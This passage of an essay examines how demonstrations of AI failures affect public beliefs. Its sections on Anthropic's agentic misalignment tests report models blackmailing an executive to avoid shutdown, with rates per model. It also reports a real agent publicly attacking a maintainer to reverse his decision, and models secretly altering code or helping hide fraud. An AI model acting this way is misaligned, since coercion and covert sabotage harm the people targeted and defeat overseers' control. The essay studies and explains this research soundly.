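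*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to the book, gives part of the reasoning. People predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works well only if the two are similar. Some old science-fiction magazine covers showed giant insects carrying off beautiful women, presumably because the artists imagined what they themselves would find attractive. An AI comes from a process quite unlike human evolution, so it may do what people do by other means. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and found its moves by searching enormous numbers of possibilities, yet one of its pawn sacrifices struck Kasparov as "a wonderful and extremely human move".

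If behaviour can look human without human causes, an AI may behave well in every situation people have seen and still lack the motives that would keep a person behaving well in a new one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to be indifferent to people rather than to hate them, and to kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else or as a step towards it.

They also reject two arguments that would help their case. One is that AI will take revenge for unpaid work, which assumes that it has human feelings. The other is that it will follow orders blindly, like a runaway lawn mower, without knowing that we wanted something different. They think a superhuman AI would know what we wanted but might not care.

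A strange failure supports only the early part of this argument, the claim that humanlike results can come from unhumanlike processes. Someone might be 95% sure that a courteous chatbot will behave well in a new situation, because a courteous person usually would. If they learn that its abilities don't go together as a person's do, they lose that reason for confidence. They should then be less sure, but this gives them no reason to expect harm. How much less sure they should be depends on evidence about the chatbot's conduct.

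Deep Blue also shows where the argument can be disputed. It worked nothing like Kasparov but played as well as he did, because IBM built it to win and could easily check whether it won. Systems that work differently can produce the same results when developers can test for those results. The dispute is over whether an AI's good conduct will carry over from the situations in which developers train and test it to other situations.

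Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book lacks the great deal of evidence its title would lead readers to expect. They are hardly neutral, since they say critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. In a review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) treats the matter as open.

### Too weak to be dangerous?

People have long drawn the opposite conclusion. In 1989 Kasparov said he would never lose to a machine and doubted that one could ever write a novel or poetry. More recently, an article in the Indian publication The Wire argued that there is "no obvious path" from today's models, which predict the next word, sound or pixel, to an AI that could form a hostile intent or escape every attempt to contain it. Its argument rests on how the models work rather than on a particular blunder. Yudkowsky and Soares, however,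 do not predict hostile intent.

Kasparov's 1996 remark is a purer case of reasoning from failure. He had spotted a real weakness and won by exploiting it, but he was wrong to use it as a forecast. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* describes his error as "This mind isn't humanlike. So it can't work!" and calls the reverse error, that a mind that works must be humanlike, the other side of the same fallacy.

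A weakness limits the harm a system can do only if the harm requires the missing ability. Claude Fable 5 failed nearly all the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers*, but that would not stop it from using its coding skill against a company's network. Other software may also make up for a weakness, as Meyerson and colleagues' voting method did on the Tower of Hanoi. A weakness can still be a good reason to think a particular model is safe for now, but someone has to test the abilities that each kind of harm would require.

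AI systems can also do harm through incompetence, and people can worry about this without believing in hostile or alien minds. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) uses the real case of Tammy Dobbs, a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy. The state brought in an algorithm to calculate how much home care its residents should get, and it cut her hours from 56 a week to 32.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

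The most widely reported demonstration of AI misconduct showed humanlike behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes experiments in which a language model managed the email of a fictional company. In one, Claude Opus 4 read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that day. It wrote to him that his wife and the board would receive details of the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

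Anthropic ran versions of this scenario on 16 models from several developers, 100 times each. In one version, the model faced replacement and its instructions, such as to serve American interests, conflicted with the company's new plans. In another, the only pressure was replacement by a model with the same goals. A control version had neither pressure.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only | Neither |
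|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 0% |

Most people who hear about the blackmail will probably conclude that the AI wanted to survive. That explanation fits Claude Opus 4 better than GPT-4.1, which almost never resorted to blackmail when replacement was the only threat it faced. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from anything like a drive for self-preservation and how much from faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

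Its researchers later settled on a less humanlike explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat and left it unprepared for acting on its own. They think the model then treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the humanlike motive came from fiction written by people.

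### Was the test contrived?

Anthropic's researchers had deliberately ruled out other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind, that nobody could reach the rest of the board in time, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, called the scenarios "highly contrived" and described the behaviour as design flaws that the coverage had presented as cunning.

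*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes a broader criticism, comparing research on scheming, in which an AI would covertly pursue bad aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and saw too many human traits in their animals. Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to learn from those mistakes.

Defenders reply that the purpose was to search for failures, as Anthropic said. A single case, even in an artificial situation, can refute the claim that safety training reliably prevents such conduct, but it can't show how often an AI would do the same in an ordinary office.

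By Bayes' rule, blackmail by a model is weaker evidence of bad aims the more likely a decent model would be to do the same. Suppose a listener starts with even odds that a model's aims are decent, and a model with bad aims would resort to blackmail in 90% of runs. If a decent model would do so in 10%, one instance of blackmail cuts the chance that the aims are decent from 50% to 10%. If the scenario pushes so hard that a decent model would do it in 80%, the chance falls only to 47%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a defence of such tests, calls for something close to them, a measure of how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards extreme action.

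Critics might also suspect that the models were playing along with an obvious test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. In 500 runs, it called the situation real in about 107 and a test in 324. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. If it had been playing along, the rate should have been higher in the runs it called a test. This does not settle the question, because what a model writes about its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

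In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such conduct outside simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a real incident. A volunteer who helps maintain widely used software rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This is one incident, and the agent's behavior, too, would be easy to understand in a person.

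### Spreading the blame to other systems

People who learn that one AI system failed may expect others to fail too. Longoni and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, 205 people read about Tammy Dobbs. Half read that an algorithm had cut her hours and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get the same calculations wrong in Kentucky. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap in another of the experiments, and scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI made no difference.

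Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people believe algorithms resemble one another more than humans do. In one experiment, they told some participants that a different contractor trains each state's algorithm and that the algorithms have little in common. Participants who weren't told this rated the algorithm 0.89 points more likely to fail than the person, but among those who were, the gap was 0.19 points and no longer statistically reliable. In another experiment, the gap disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

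Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so the results don't show how much reading about it lowered trust. Participants may have already expected more errors from algorithms, although the effect of the note on contractors suggests this was not the whole reason. The errors were also ordinary ones, since officials miscalculate benefits too.

The apparent conflict between this finding and the narrow lessons drawn by the Berlin trainees and the people in Vafa and colleagues' study may arise because Longoni and colleagues asked about a different system doing the *same* job. People may generalise widely across systems but narrowly across tasks. An audience that sees one chatbot miscount letters could then expect every chatbot to miscount them, including newer ones that don't, and still trust all of them with contracts. No experiment has tested both kinds of generalisation together.

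Generalising across systems is sometimes right. Models that read text in tokens had the same trouble with spelling, and 15 of the 16 models Anthropic tested resorted to blackmail at least once in the harshest version of the scenario. A speaker who knows a fault is widespread should say how many systems researchers have tested for it.

### What messages about risk do to an audience

Some critics fear that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none.

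In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious present harms would be were 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

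Raising concern in a survey is easier than getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the message with their own lives. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they have good reason to care which messages work.

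Neither project tested failure demonstrations. The closest test is in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). In one part of it, 97 Americans without a background in computing read three texts about the dangers of AI and answered questions before and after. The texts were Anthropic's account of the blackmail tests, an interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and an overview of catastrophic risks that mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive tweets within a day of its release.

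Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for fear of losing control over AI was inconclusive. The change in views of AI's effect on society is the most convincing result, because the researchers asked the same question both times. For safety testing, they asked different questions before and after, always in the same order, so part of the change may be due to the questions.

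After reading the texts, participants also used more anthropomorphic language to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong. But their Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a change than no change, is only 2.7, and they call a similar value weak in the next paragraph. If the effect is real, a frightening story about a scheming AI may strengthen the habit of anthropomorphizing AI, which examples of strange errors are supposed to break.

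In the main part of the same study, another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some explanations described how models "think" and "make decisions", while others avoided such words. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views in a single session, which offers some reassurance to speakers who worry about their choice of verbs.

Everyone in the smaller group read all three texts, so the separate effect of the blackmail story is unknown. It also seems that no one has compared a risk message that includes a non-humanlike failure with the same message without it, so claims that such examples alert people to the danger, or lead them to treat it as a joke, are still guesses.

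Many people in the United States are already worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, and in a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. We can't tell from these polls what made people worry, but an audience this concerned may respond differently from the one Hoes and Gilardi studied in 2024.

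### How a demonstration ages

Absurd errors are appealing as evidence partly because an audience can easily check them, but this also makes a speaker easy to refute if the example is outdated. Someone who hears in 2026 that chatbots can't count the r's in "strawberry" can open one on a phone and see it count them correctly. The listener may then doubt the speaker's other claims, including the true ones. Nobody has measured how much credibility speakers lose this way, but outdated examples already drew a complaint in the dispute over Apple's puzzles.

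Developers are especially likely to fix a famous failure, and the fix may be narrow. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on made-up dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike those dilemmas, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the dilemmas. The 96% figure therefore doesn't describe current models, but it is a mistake to conclude from the near-zero figure that the underlying problem has gone.

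In follow-up work, Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples that only showed an AI resisting temptation to misbehave. Its rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well on those tests and better on a broader assessment of conduct. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models. They give some support both to Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that good behaviour may not extend beyond its training and to the hope that better training can extend it.

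New demonstrations have replaced the old one. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures in simulated workplaces and found models from several developers that secretly changed code or helped a user conceal fraud. They warn against reading much into how often each model did so, because they tailored the scenarios to some of the models. A low rate may mean only that they had not found a situation where that model fails.

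A claim about a pattern of errors will stay true longer than a claim about one error. A speaker could say that models in 2024 miscounted letters, that a later generation counted letters but failed at visual puzzles most people can solve, and that users could not have guessed either weakness from what the models did well. That statement will still be true if developers fix the visual puzzles next year, but the speaker should stop using it if no new weaknesses turn up.

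### What to tell the audience

The experiments suggest that a speaker who shows an AI failure should state five things with it, starting with which model made the error and when, so that listeners don't blame every system or assume that nothing has changed since. Longoni and colleagues' note about different contractors shows that one sentence can be enough to stop people from treating all algorithms alike.

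Listeners also need to know how often the error occurs. The parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment could not have known that they were seeing an unusually bad sample of the chatbot's answers. The speaker should also give the rate in the control condition if researchers went looking for the failure.

A demonstration of a strange failure is more useful if it also shows what the same model does well, preferably on a harder task of the same kind. In the diagram experiment, people saw the tool's successes beside its failures and didn't reliably penalize it more for failing at simple diagrams. Without the successes, an audience may decide that the system is stupid and be unprepared when it turns out to be good at something dangerous.

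Explaining the cause of a failure helps people predict the next one, as it did for players who knew the rule behind an AI's lapses in a simulated battle. Speakers who don't know the cause should say so, because people will otherwise explain the failure with a plausible story about a confused or scheming machine.

Finally, the speaker should say which conclusions the failure does not support. This has to be specific, because a general reassurance like the one in the skin-cancer experiment may cancel the warning.

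| What to state | The "strawberry" miscount | The blackmail test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | OpenAI's models, well into 2024; later ones count correctly | Claude Opus 4, 2025; near zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| How often | Often for this word, which says little about other tasks | 96 of 100 runs under the most pressure, none without it |
| What the model does well | Legal questions, among much else | Normally refuses harmful requests, and preferred ethical options when it had them |
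| Why it happens | The models read tokens, not letters | Probably gaps in safety training, filled by stories about AI |
| What does not follow | That the model is bad at law, or that it is harmless | That an office assistant is likely to blackmail anyone, or that newer models have good aims |

No one has tested these five statements together. Adding five qualifications to a striking example will make it less striking, so a campaigner who only wants to raise alarm may do better without them. They are meant for speakers who want their audience to have accurate beliefs.

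The choice of example matters as much as what is presented with it. A miscount can support a warning to check a chatbot's spelling, and an invented court case can support a warning to look up citations. A speaker arguing that an AI's aims may differ from ours needs an example of conduct, such as the blackmail test or emergent misalignment. With any of these examples, the speaker could ask the audience to predict what the model will do, as the French pupils did with their prompts, before revealing the answer. A second case could then test whether the audience's predictions have improved.
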